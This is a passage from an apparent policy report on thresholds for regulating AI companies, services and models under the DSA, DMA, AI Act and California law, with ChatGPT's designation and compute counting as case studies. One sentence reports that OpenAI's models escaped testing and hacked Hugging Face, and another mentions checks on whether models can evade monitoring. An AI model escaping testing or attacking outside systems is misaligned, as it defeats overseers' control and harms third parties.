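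Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the opposite manoeuvre, in which a developer spreads its spending over several companies so that none reaches the threshold. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and evasion would be easy to spot among so few frontier developers. These safeguards address sham separations but not real ones, such as when a group of researchers leaves to found an independent company and licenses their former employer's model. The new company may control a frontier model after spending almost nothing. The model would remain in the tier under the AI Act, because the computation used to train it does not change when another company provides the model.

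New laboratories are harder still. The words about planned spending bring in a newcomer with a large budget before it has spent the money, but a frugal laboratory stays out, like the one in the earlier example that spent USD 600 million a year. With the computing for a 10^26 FLOP run at about USD 140 million, a laboratory could pay for three runs in a year, spend as much again on staff and experiments, and still be below USD 1 billion:

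3 × 140 + 420 = USD 840 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of gap a more serious objection than evasion. They admit they have no very good answer for developers well behind the frontier, to whom dangerous capabilities might spread. They reply that the largest laboratories will still pose distinctive risks and need their own regime. That is a fair reason to have an entity-based tier, but not to rely on it alone. For catastrophic harm, it is safer to use a spending test alongside a test of the model, with either one enough to bring a developer into the tier.

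### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The DSA's treatment of ChatGPT is an example of applying a service-based unit to a general-purpose AI product. Since 2024, both OpenAI and the Commission have treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines, and OpenAI has published EU user numbers for its search features. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million monthly users as of October 2024 and an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just short of the 45 million threshold. OpenAI's next figure, published on 22 October 2025, was 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

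The 120.4 million users clearly exceeded the DSA's threshold of 45 million, but it was harder to decide whether a system that composes answers is a search engine. According to GDN Online, a Commission spokesman told reporters that large language models needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis". The DSA's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, covers an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and that returns results "in any format".

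Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), by Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi, relied heavily on that last phrase. ChatGPT scans relevant websites and summarizes them for the user, with sources on request, so it serves the function of a search engine without returning a list of links. The article also cited the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X, in which the Commission put substance ahead of formal classification.

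It is harder to classify ChatGPT as an "intermediary", because intermediaries in the DSA carry or store information that other people provide, whereas ChatGPT generates its own text. Schaal and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT stores its users' feedback and therefore hosts their content. This argument is strained, since almost any website stores something its users have typed.

Others thought ChatGPT belonged in two categories. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), an article by Lorente and Gardhouse, described it as part search engine and part online platform, with custom applications and persistent conversations as platform features. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought it also had a function close to a publisher's, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*.

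The platform label carried a legal risk. Companies that host other people's material generally have a "safe harbour", meaning that they are not liable for it merely because a user uploaded it. The Next Web argued that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were third-party material too. The search engine label reduces this risk but may not remove it, because the DSA also defines search engines as intermediaries.

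The Commission had to take a position in a parallel case under the DMA, which defines a search engine in almost the same way as the DSA. Google has to share search data with rival search engines, and its parent, Alphabet, wanted to exclude chatbots. Alphabet argued that they were virtual assistants, which people use for different purposes and which cannot handle searches for a particular website by name. On 16 July 2026 the Commission rejected both points. According to PPC Land, it found that chatbots can supply links to particular websites, and that the component that searches the web for them crawls, indexes and ranks pages as a traditional search engine does.

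Six weeks later, on 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a VLOSE. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to queries partly by searching the web. The Commission based its decision on the figure of 159.1 million monthly users, which OpenAI had published on 27 April, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already in the category, and Bing had declared fewer users than ChatGPT, at 119 million.

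The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page has since reported an average of 185.6 million monthly EU users for the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

OpenAI did not publish the date on which ChatGPT search crossed 45 million. If the six-month average grew steadily from 41.3 million to 120.4 million, it rose by about 13.2 million a month and passed the threshold in the first half of April 2025.

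| Stage | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the threshold to publishing the number | April 2025 (estimate) | 22 October 2025 | About 6 months |
| Publishing the number to designation | 22 October 2025 | 31 August 2026 | About 10 months |
| Designation to the extra duties | 31 August 2026 | Start of January 2027 | 4 months |
| Whole process | April 2025 (estimate) | Start of January 2027 | About 20 months |

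The six-month reporting cycle explains the first delay, and the statute sets the length of the last. The Commission spent the ten months in between deciding how to classify ChatGPT, while the number of ChatGPT search users grew by a third. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu two years after designating it. At that pace, any first fine for OpenAI would come in August 2028, more than three years after ChatGPT is estimated to have crossed the threshold.

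X was already in the DSA's upper tier, so in January 2026 the Commission could open an investigation into Grok, the chatbot inside the social network, without first deciding what kind of service a chatbot is. Under a service-based law, when a chatbot's duties begin can depend on whether its owner offers it separately or puts it inside an older product.

### Whether the designation covers conversation

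The 159.1 million people in the count used ChatGPT's search features, but the designation names "ChatGPT" without separating its functions, and many conversations involve no web search. Il Sole 24 Ore noted that it is therefore unclear whether the duties apply only to search or to the whole service. In The Next Web's election example, the DSA should now cover a request to name the local candidates but may not cover a conversation about which of them to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objected that the law's strongest duties would miss risks such as emotional dependency and addictive design.

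A designated provider must assess risks from its service and from "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a related system. OpenAI could counter that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if the chat function is excluded, a proper assessment of search would have to examine the model's training data and how it selects and ranks sources.

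The broad reading makes more technical sense wherever the same model writes answers with and without web search. If a model tends to flatter its users, a risk assessment limited to answers that use web search will miss much of the problem. The user count gives legal support to the narrow reading, though, because OpenAI and the Commission reached the threshold figure by counting search alone.

The AI Act covers the models behind ChatGPT whether or not they search the web, but its systemic risk rules concern other dangers. The Next Web reports that the EU's expert group singled out risks including nuclear and biological weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the guidance focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights. A teenager's dependency on a chatbot could therefore escape the strictest duties of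 both laws.

### Generative AI and the DMA's list

On 28 April 2026, the day after OpenAI published the 159.1 million figure, the Commission completed its first review of the DMA and declined to add generative AI to the list of core platform services. The Commission had received more than 450 contributions, and AI and cloud computing drew the most attention, according to *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026).

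The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the review, sorts respondents' views on AI into three groups. Many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly. A large group wanted the law changed, either to add a category for models and chatbots or to widen the definition of a search engine. Some in this group also wanted gatekeepers to share chat histories and model parameters. A smaller group, including gatekeepers, thought that competition in AI was strong and intervention premature.

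The Commission sided mainly with the first camp. Gatekeepers had been subject to the DMA's duties for only two years, and AI was still maturing. The duties were already having some effect on AI products. Microsoft, for example, had let users assign the Copilot key on its keyboards to other AI services. The Commission had also opened proceedings on rivals' access to Android and to Google's search data, and investigations into cloud services on which AI companies depend. It could use ordinary competition law for conduct outside the DMA, as it was doing against a Meta policy that kept other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp.

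All these measures concern companies that are already gatekeepers or may become gatekeepers for cloud computing. They help independent AI developers against the incumbents, but would do nothing about a chatbot company that became a gateway itself. Adding a category would not impose duties automatically, since a company would still have to meet the DMA's other conditions. The Commission's caution is easier to defend on the ground that the duties might suit a chatbot badly, because legislators wrote them with app stores and marketplaces in mind.

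The critics Kirkwood quotes had other priorities. Sebastien Pant of the European Consumer Organisation wanted the rules on interoperability extended to social media. Aline Blankertz of Rebalance Now, a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power, objected that the review did not mention American pressure to weaken enforcement. The consultation responses still contain the fullest case for a generative AI category.

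Waiting has a cost because a new category takes years. The Commission would first carry out a market investigation, for which it has 18 months, and then propose an amendment. The DMA itself took 23 months from proposal to entry into force, and about ten more can pass between a company's meeting the thresholds and full compliance:

18 + 23 + 10 = 51 months.

A short amendment might pass faster, but a three- or four-year process is long for a product that grew from 11 million users to 120 million in a year.

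Two existing categories could cover chatbots sooner. After the July decision on Google's data, the Commission can hardly deny that a chatbot with web search is a search engine under the DMA. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, Google may in some cases charge an extra margin to data recipients that meet the gatekeeper thresholds, so the Commission has already considered rivals of that size. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched", provided that OpenAI meets the tests. Google has challenged the July order, mainly over privacy, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026). The classification could change if the courts also examine who qualifies as a search engine.

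The other category is the virtual assistant. The DMA defines it as software that processes requests or questions and uses them to give access to other services or control connected devices. The Commission has never designated one, and by April no company had notified it of an assistant that met the thresholds. The definition is a rather poor fit for a chatbot that only writes answers but a very good one for an AI agent that books a table or sends an email. The Commission has promised to examine whether some AI services belong in this category. It would be awkward for Alphabet to object to including its own chatbot, Gemini, because the company has argued that chatbots with search are virtual assistants.

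### Lists, definitions and distribution

A list of service types gives companies certainty. A company whose product is plainly not on the DMA's list knows that it has no gatekeeper duties for that product, however many users the product gains. But a new kind of product stays outside the law until someone amends the list or fits the product into an existing category. Broad definitions shorten this delay but invite disputes over what they cover. Legislators wrote "in any format" into the DSA before ChatGPT existed, and the phrase let the Commission bring ChatGPT into the law's upper tier without new legislation, but only after ten months.

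Regulating by model avoids the problem of naming products, because training compute can be counted whether the result is a chatbot, a coding tool or something without a name. But training compute is a poor measure of power that comes from distribution. Meta could keep rival assistants off WhatsApp because it owned WhatsApp, regardless of how good its own models were. In its July decision, the Commission found that Alphabet's chatbots are better than their rivals at finding web content because of the data Google Search has collected. Neither advantage would show up in a count of training operations. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's registered users, but a modest model installed by default on millions of phones could influence more people than a frontier model and still fall far below 10^25 FLOP.

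An AI law can designate more than one kind of unit if it matches each to a duty. The duty to test for dangerous capabilities should apply to the model, and testing should start before any service exists. The duty to protect against theft and insider sabotage should apply to the developer. Duties about children or emotional dependency should apply to the service, because they depend on how it presents a model to its users. Every designation decision should state which functions it covers, so that a company in OpenAI's position knows before its deadline how much of the product it has to assess.

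## Choosing a measure of size: turnover, market value, spending or computing power

Whether a law designates companies, services or models, it needs a number to separate the large ones from the rest. California's frontier AI statute offers useful criteria for choosing one. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the statute's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, how simple the calculation is, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A regulator would also want to know how easily a company could alter the number without changing anything that matters.

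Early warning is especially important for AI because accidents can happen before the first sale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law after the company's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends requiring independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. A duty that starts during training cannot depend on annual turnover, which nobody can calculate until the year's sales are in.

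### Turnover

Turnover, a company's sales over a year, is the easiest measure to check. Auditors examine it, companies report it to tax authorities, and competition regulators have long used it to decide which mergers to review. It is also a fair guide to market power, because customers who pay a company a lot usually need something it sells.

The main weakness of turnover as a measure is that it lags behind a company's growth. California's upper tier depends on the previous year's revenue, as the National Law Review notes, so a developer that earns USD 200 million in 2026 and USD 600 million in 2027 would enter the tier on 1 January 2028 and could release several models before then. The DMA requires turnover above its threshold for three years, so a fast-growing company would qualify even later.

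Large sales are hard to conceal, but companies have some choice in how they record them. Suppose customers pay USD 700 million for a developer's models through a cloud provider that keeps 30 percent. The developer may record the full USD 700 million or only the USD 490 million it receives, depending on which company counts as the seller. California's threshold of USD 500 million lies between the two amounts. Under the DMA, a company must also work out which of its sales took place in the EU. A company that gives its product away to attract users has hardly any turnover, however many people rely on it.

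### Market value

The DMA accepts market value as an alternative to turnover partly because some companies have many users but do not yet earn much from them. Recital 17 says that high turnover combined with many users shows that a company can already make money from those users, while a high market value shows that it could do so soon. It also treats both measures as signs of financial strength, which a company can use to buy up rivals.

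A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so it can rise years before the profits exist. Suppose investors expect a company to make nothing for four years and then EUR 9 billion a year indefinitely, and they want a return of 8 percent. The company is worth about

(9 ÷ 0.08) ÷ 1.08^4 = EUR 83 billion,

which is above the DMA's threshold of EUR 75 billion. If investors later decide that the profits will take another four years to arrive, the value drops to EUR 61 billion. The company's products, customers and models may be exactly the same as before.

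For an unlisted company, the DMA substitutes an "equivalent fair market value", and the Commission may adopt a method for calculating it. The obvious starting point is the latest funding round. If investors pay EUR 1.6 billion for 2 percent of a company, the headline valuation is EUR 80 billion. But investors in such rounds usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before other shareholders get anything. If preferred shares make up 30 percent of the company and each ordinary share is worth 20 percent less, the company as a whole is worth

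(0.3 × 80) + (0.7 × 64) = EUR 68.8 billion.

The company would meet the financial test under only one of these two methods. A valuer could also look at the price employees get when they sell their shares, or compare the company with listed competitors. The company holds most of the information, and it wants a high valuation when raising money and a low one when dealing with the regulator. The valuation is also global, and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has argued that its value came mainly from its business in China.

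Swings in AI valuations matter less for leading laboratories valued far above the DMA's threshold than for those closer to it. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of USD 1.3 trillion, but the listing did not calm markets. Anthropic's value would have to fall by more than 90 percent to reach the threshold, whereas a much smaller fall would be enough for a laboratory worth EUR 100 billion. The DMA uses an average over the financial year, which smooths out brief shocks but also delays the effect of lasting ones. A company worth EUR 110 billion for six months and EUR 50 billion for the next six has an average value of EUR 80 billion and still meets the test.

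The worst feature of market value for a safety tier is that a laboratory could drop out of the tier after a crash, just when it was short of money and tempted to cut its security budget. Drafters who used market value would therefore need to set a minimum period for companies to stay in the tier. Even then, the measure would bring in valuable companies that train no advanced models.

### The case for training compute as a first filter

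Training compute does best on timing. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out the fullest case for it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), when US and European rules based on compute were new. The paper starts from scaling laws, which are observed regularities in how models improve as developers use more computation. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by a roughly constant percentage, and a lower loss usually goes with greater ability. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them.

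Practical advantages were just as important to the argument. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training and calculate it easily afterwards. A company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without learning how the model works. The threshold is hard to evade because a developer that cuts computation to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model. Training that uses more computation also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies.

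Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and proposed using it only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They thought direct measures of capability tracked risk better but were too hard to obtain in time. They also suggested combining compute with the number of users to identify the most widely used models, although nobody knows that number before release.

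### What has weakened the count

Algorithmic progress steadily lowers the computation needed for a given level of ability. The summary of Rijo (2026), *Explaining frontier model*, describes a frontier model as "a moving label" that lawmakers have pinned to fixed numbers. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about four and a half years.

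Small experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggest a slightly faster pace. Patel and Han combined published training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that gain came from choosing and cleaning text, which adds little to a count of training operations.

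Other techniques save compute in a single step. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that reusing an existing model, for example through distillation, can cut a new model's training compute to as little as a tenth. Model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model, saves between 20 and 76 percent. A model that would take 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch might therefore take 10^25 with distillation and fall just outside the EU presumption, which applies only above 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

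Developers can reduce training compute most by using more computation when the model runs. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a developer that uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can typically manage with about a hundredth of the training compute, which would bring a model from 10^26 operations down to 10^24. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) describes methods that now let a model keep improving with more computation per task than it used in training. Tillman thinks this makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. It also means that a model's training compute doesn't indicate what a customer with a very large budget could get out of it.

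Low-compute models can have other weaknesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

### Disputes over what to count

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the computing power used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune a model many times, so a regulator would have to keep remeasuring it. Recital 111 of the AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California also counts later training, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, but the state's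 law does not mention synthetic data.

Consider a model whose developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on producing synthetic data. The total depends on the rule:

| Counting rule | What counts | Total FLOP | More than 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pretraining | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| California, read literally | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
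| AI Act, recital 111 | All three | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

It is now better to count the computation used after pretraining as well as during it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, can greatly improve a model without any change to its pretraining. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Counting only pretraining would probably not have distinguished them. As a compromise for US rules, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original computation.

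The amount of work in a single operation depends on the precision of the numbers used. Chips perform more operations per second when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, the 8-bit format is 4.4 times as fast as the 16-bit one, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same number of hours and report 3 × 10^25 operations in the 16-bit format and 1.3 × 10^26 in the 8-bit one. A statute could avoid this by converting every operation to one standard precision.

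### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the thresholds

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published evidence of how far capability has diverged from compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories limit themselves by pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN quotes Kaplan as saying that many used "considerably less", and a clarification from Anthropic's side confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning.

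Under California's definition, then, most of Anthropic's new models in 2026 were not frontier models. The company probably remains a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and Nesov thinks its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to most of its releases. A competitor that trained only models below the threshold would be outside both of California's tiers, even with USD 10 billion in revenue.

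The 10^26 threshold may still catch the most powerful systems, which are arguably the ones that matter most, but the margin looks thin. Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that training methods have since become about three times as efficient. If so, a developer using those methods could match it with 10^26 FLOP and fall outside the definition, which requires more than 10^26.

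The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP works better. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside California's definition but is nine times the EU figure. Kaplan's statement gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that every recent Claude model is above 10^25. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a model that now takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be reproduced with 10^25 after 16 months, and one that now takes 9 × 10^25 after a little over four years. Distillation could make either wait much shorter.

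This is also relevant to David Sacks's question about whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. Some top-performing models now take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so raising the federal threshold to California's level of 10^26 would exclude systems that Sacks might want to regulate.

The disclosure also raises doubts about whether outsiders can verify computing power. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he lowered the figure after Kaplan's post. If a well-informed observer can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator will need access to the developer's records or its cloud provider's bills. Some large developers own their data centres, so they have no independent provider for the regulator to ask.

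Pretraining loss would be a poor replacement for compute because it does not reflect reinforcement learning and companies measure it on different datasets. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI itself is doing. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that evaluators at METR, an independent research group, are finding capabilities harder to measure. A rough number that is available before training is still more useful for deciding who must submit to testing.

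### Research spending as a middle course

Spending on AI research, the measure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based trigger, falls between the financial measures and training compute. Like market value, it covers a laboratory that has no sales, but it does not depend on investor sentiment. It also includes the many experiments that go into a model, which a count of the compute used in the final training run omits.

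There is some evidence that these experiments drive progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling computing power with the same labour speeds up progress by about 37 percent, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts that share below half, because the company would also have had good reason to expand its computing power for experiments. The exponents behind the doubling estimates are assumptions, but a laboratory probably could not stay at the frontier for long without large research resources.

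The level of a spending threshold also matters. A Michigan bill would cover developers that spend USD 100 million a year and USD 5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation. At the earlier rate of USD 2 per chip-hour, USD 5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. As computing gets cheaper, that sum will pay for a more capable model.

A spending trigger can work early if it includes planned spending, but the figure is hard to check. Published accounts seldom separate advanced AI from other research, and a private company may publish none. Even honest accountants can reach very different totals:

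- A laboratory that buys USD 3 billion of chips can record the whole sum in the first year or spread it over five years at USD 600 million a year. Only the first method takes it past a threshold of USD 1 billion.
- A cloud company that has invested in a laboratory may give it a discount or accept shares as payment. Computing worth USD 1.2 billion at market prices could then appear as USD 700 million.

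Measuring research compute in chip-hours would avoid both problems, since a discount does not change how long a chip runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, hours used, model and purpose, and that auditors check the log. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. An error of that size would make little difference to a company's tier unless the company was very close to the threshold. Deciding which work counts as improving capabilities is harder, especially when AI agents do both product engineering and research.

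Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a breakdown of how the company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. A California bill of 7 December 2026 would require large frontier developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they allocate their computing power, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

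Only companies already in the tier would file those reports, though, so a regulator could not use them to find new ones. The DSA solves a similar problem by making all platforms publish their user numbers. An AI law could require a short yearly return from anyone whose research compute exceeds, say, a tenth of the threshold.

The table rates each measure as a trigger used alone.

| Measure | Market power | Reach | Dangerous capability |
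|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Good: paying customers are evidence of dependence, though the figure arrives late | Fair: it rises with paid use but omits free services | Poor: a laboratory can train a frontier model before it sells anything |
| Market value | Fair: it can reveal future power early, but it moves with investors' expectations | Poor: a company can be worth a great deal with few users | Poor to fair: it includes well-funded laboratories without sales, along with many companies that train no advanced models |
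| Training compute | Poor: it does not reflect distribution or customers' ability to leave | Poor: an unreleased model has the same count as a popular one | Fair: it is available before training and still useful at 10^25, but distillation and run-time computation weaken it |
| Research spending | Poor to fair: it shows financial strength but not dependence | Poor: research needs no users | Fair to good: it covers experiments as well as the final run, but it misses frugal laboratories and depends on accounting choices |

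## Counting users

The DMA and the DSA measure a service's reach directly, by counting its users. The count depends on the definition of "user", which can include anyone from a paying subscriber to a person who looked at one page, so it is less concrete than it may seem next to a valuation. In one case, the Commission and a company reached totals for the same service that differed by more than 50 million users.

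### One click or one glance

An annex to the DMA sets out how to count users. For each core platform service, a person counts once a month and a business once a year, however often they use it. One action is enough, such as a query on a search engine, a click or scroll on a marketplace, or a question to a virtual assistant. For advertising services, people count if they were shown an advertisement. The German Startup Association's *DMA Statement* (2022), written while the act was under negotiation, objected that the definition for marketplaces and similar services would significantly widen the law's scope.

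Companies must try not to count anyone twice. The preferred figures under the annex are those for signed-in users, which carry the lowest risk of duplication. If people also use the service without signing in, the company must supply a second figure based on identifiers such as cookies or IP addresses. Someone who uses a search engine on a phone, a laptop and a tablet without signing in may appear in that figure three times. The annex gives companies no legal basis for tracking people to remove such duplicates, so they may submit their best approximation. They must explain their method, and the Commission can demand a different metric if it doubts the result.

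The DSA counts "active recipients". On a platform, these are people who post something or are exposed to what others have posted. On a search engine, they are people who enter a query and see the results. Under recital 77, people count even if they do not click, buy or register. The DSA has no counterpart to the DMA's annex on counting users. Article 33 allows the Commission to lay down a counting method but does not require it to, and companies have used their own.

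Even the averaging period can change the outcome. Suppose a video service has 44 million EU users in every month but one, when an unexpected hit brings in 62 million. The DMA's annex lets the company leave out an unforeseen peak, which gives an average of 44 million. The DSA uses a six-month average and has no such rule. If the peak falls within the six months, the average is

(5 × 44 + 62) ÷ 6 = 47 million.

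The service is below the DMA's user threshold and above the DSA's. If the peak came from an annual December sale, the company would have to keep that peak in the DMA average too.

The DMA defines business users separately for each type of service. A search engine's business users are the companies whose websites are in its index, whether or not they have ever dealt with it. A virtual assistant's business users are the developers who offer software or functions through it. A chatbot with 60 million users and 800 outside developers would easily have 10,000 business users if classed as a search engine, but would fall far short if classed as a virtual assistant. How the dispute over classifying chatbots is resolved will therefore determine how their users are counted. According to Prighter's *Recital 20*, a copy of that part of the DMA's preamble, the count should adequately represent a service's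 "role and reach", and the Commission may update the method as technology changes.

### Zalando's two totals

The fashion retailer Zalando brought the first company challenge to the DSA, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Zalando sells its own stock and lets other sellers use its site through a Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes it an online platform, because a platform hosts information from other people. The number of active recipients therefore depended on how many visitors had been exposed to the partners' information.

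The Commission counted all of Zalando's monthly visitors, more than 83 million. Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on the value of sales under its Partner Programme, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation of its eponymous* (2025). Only the Commission's count exceeded the threshold of 45 million.

On 3 September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partners' information and which had not. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, they shared one product page with identical text and pictures. Customers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size. The Commission could therefore treat every visitor as exposed to partners' information. Seeing a product page was enough to count as exposure, according to Courthouse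 News Service. Zalando also challenged the concept of an active user and argued that the threshold rules breached legal certainty, but the court dismissed all of its claims, the legal journal eucrim reports. The company said it would appeal.

Sales are a poor measure of exposure in any case. Zalando's figure implies that partners accounted for about 36 percent of sales. If 36 percent of product pages carried partners' information and visitors picked pages at random, the share who saw at least one such page after viewing two would be

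1 − 0.64² = 59 percent,

or about 49 million people. After five pages it would be 89 percent, or 74 million. Real visitors do not browse at random, but the total would probably still pass 45 million unless many of them left after a single page.

The ruling puts the burden of inadequate records on the company. The owners of WhatsApp and ChatGPT avoided that problem because they could separately count users of the regulated features, Channels and web search respectively. An AI company that combines regulated and unregulated functions without logging who uses which would be in Zalando's position.

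### The fee cases and the missing method

A week after the Zalando ruling, the same court annulled the Commission's decisions on the fees that Meta and TikTok owed for 2023. The DSA makes the largest services pay for their own supervision, in proportion to their user numbers. Companies had counted users in different ways, and some claimed confidentiality. The Commission therefore made its own estimates using data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and attached a common method to each fee decision.

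TikTok argued that the Commission should have used companies' self-reported totals. The General Court of the European Union rejected that argument in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). It found that the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' methods were consistent, and that a common method treated them equally. But it also found that the Commission had adopted the method in the wrong way. The calculation was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation on which the Commission must consult national experts and to which the Parliament and the Council can object. The Commission bypassed that scrutiny by attaching the method to individual decisions. The court did not decide whether TikTok's total was right.

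The General Court also held that "active recipient" must have the same meaning throughout the DSA, including for fees and designation. A counting error can matter more for designation, though. A fee depends on a service's share of all users, so a method that overcounts every service by 20 percent does not change the shares. The same error would raise a count of 40 million users to 48 million and put the service in the upper tier.

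The Commission had warned that it might need to revise a detailed method every year. The court replied that the legislators had provided for delegated acts precisely because market and technical developments can affect the count. It kept the fee decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final, so the Commission did not have to repay the money at once. The Commission then appealed, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* dates its appeal in the Meta case to 20 November 2025. The 12 months do not start while an appeal is pending.

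By the end of March 2026, eleven fee cases were before the courts, including new ones from Amazon and Zalando (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). The Commission had meanwhile made the counting method a lower priority (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, 2026). Meta and TikTok are so far above the threshold that the method affects only their fees. For smaller and hybrid services, it could determine whether they enter the upper tier (Brandstätter, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, 2026).

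An AI law with a user threshold should specify how to count users, or require the regulator to adopt a method before the first designation. The DMA's annex shows that legislators can put the method in the law itself. Its definitions will become outdated, but companies at least know in advance which actions make someone a user.

### Telegram and totals just below the threshold

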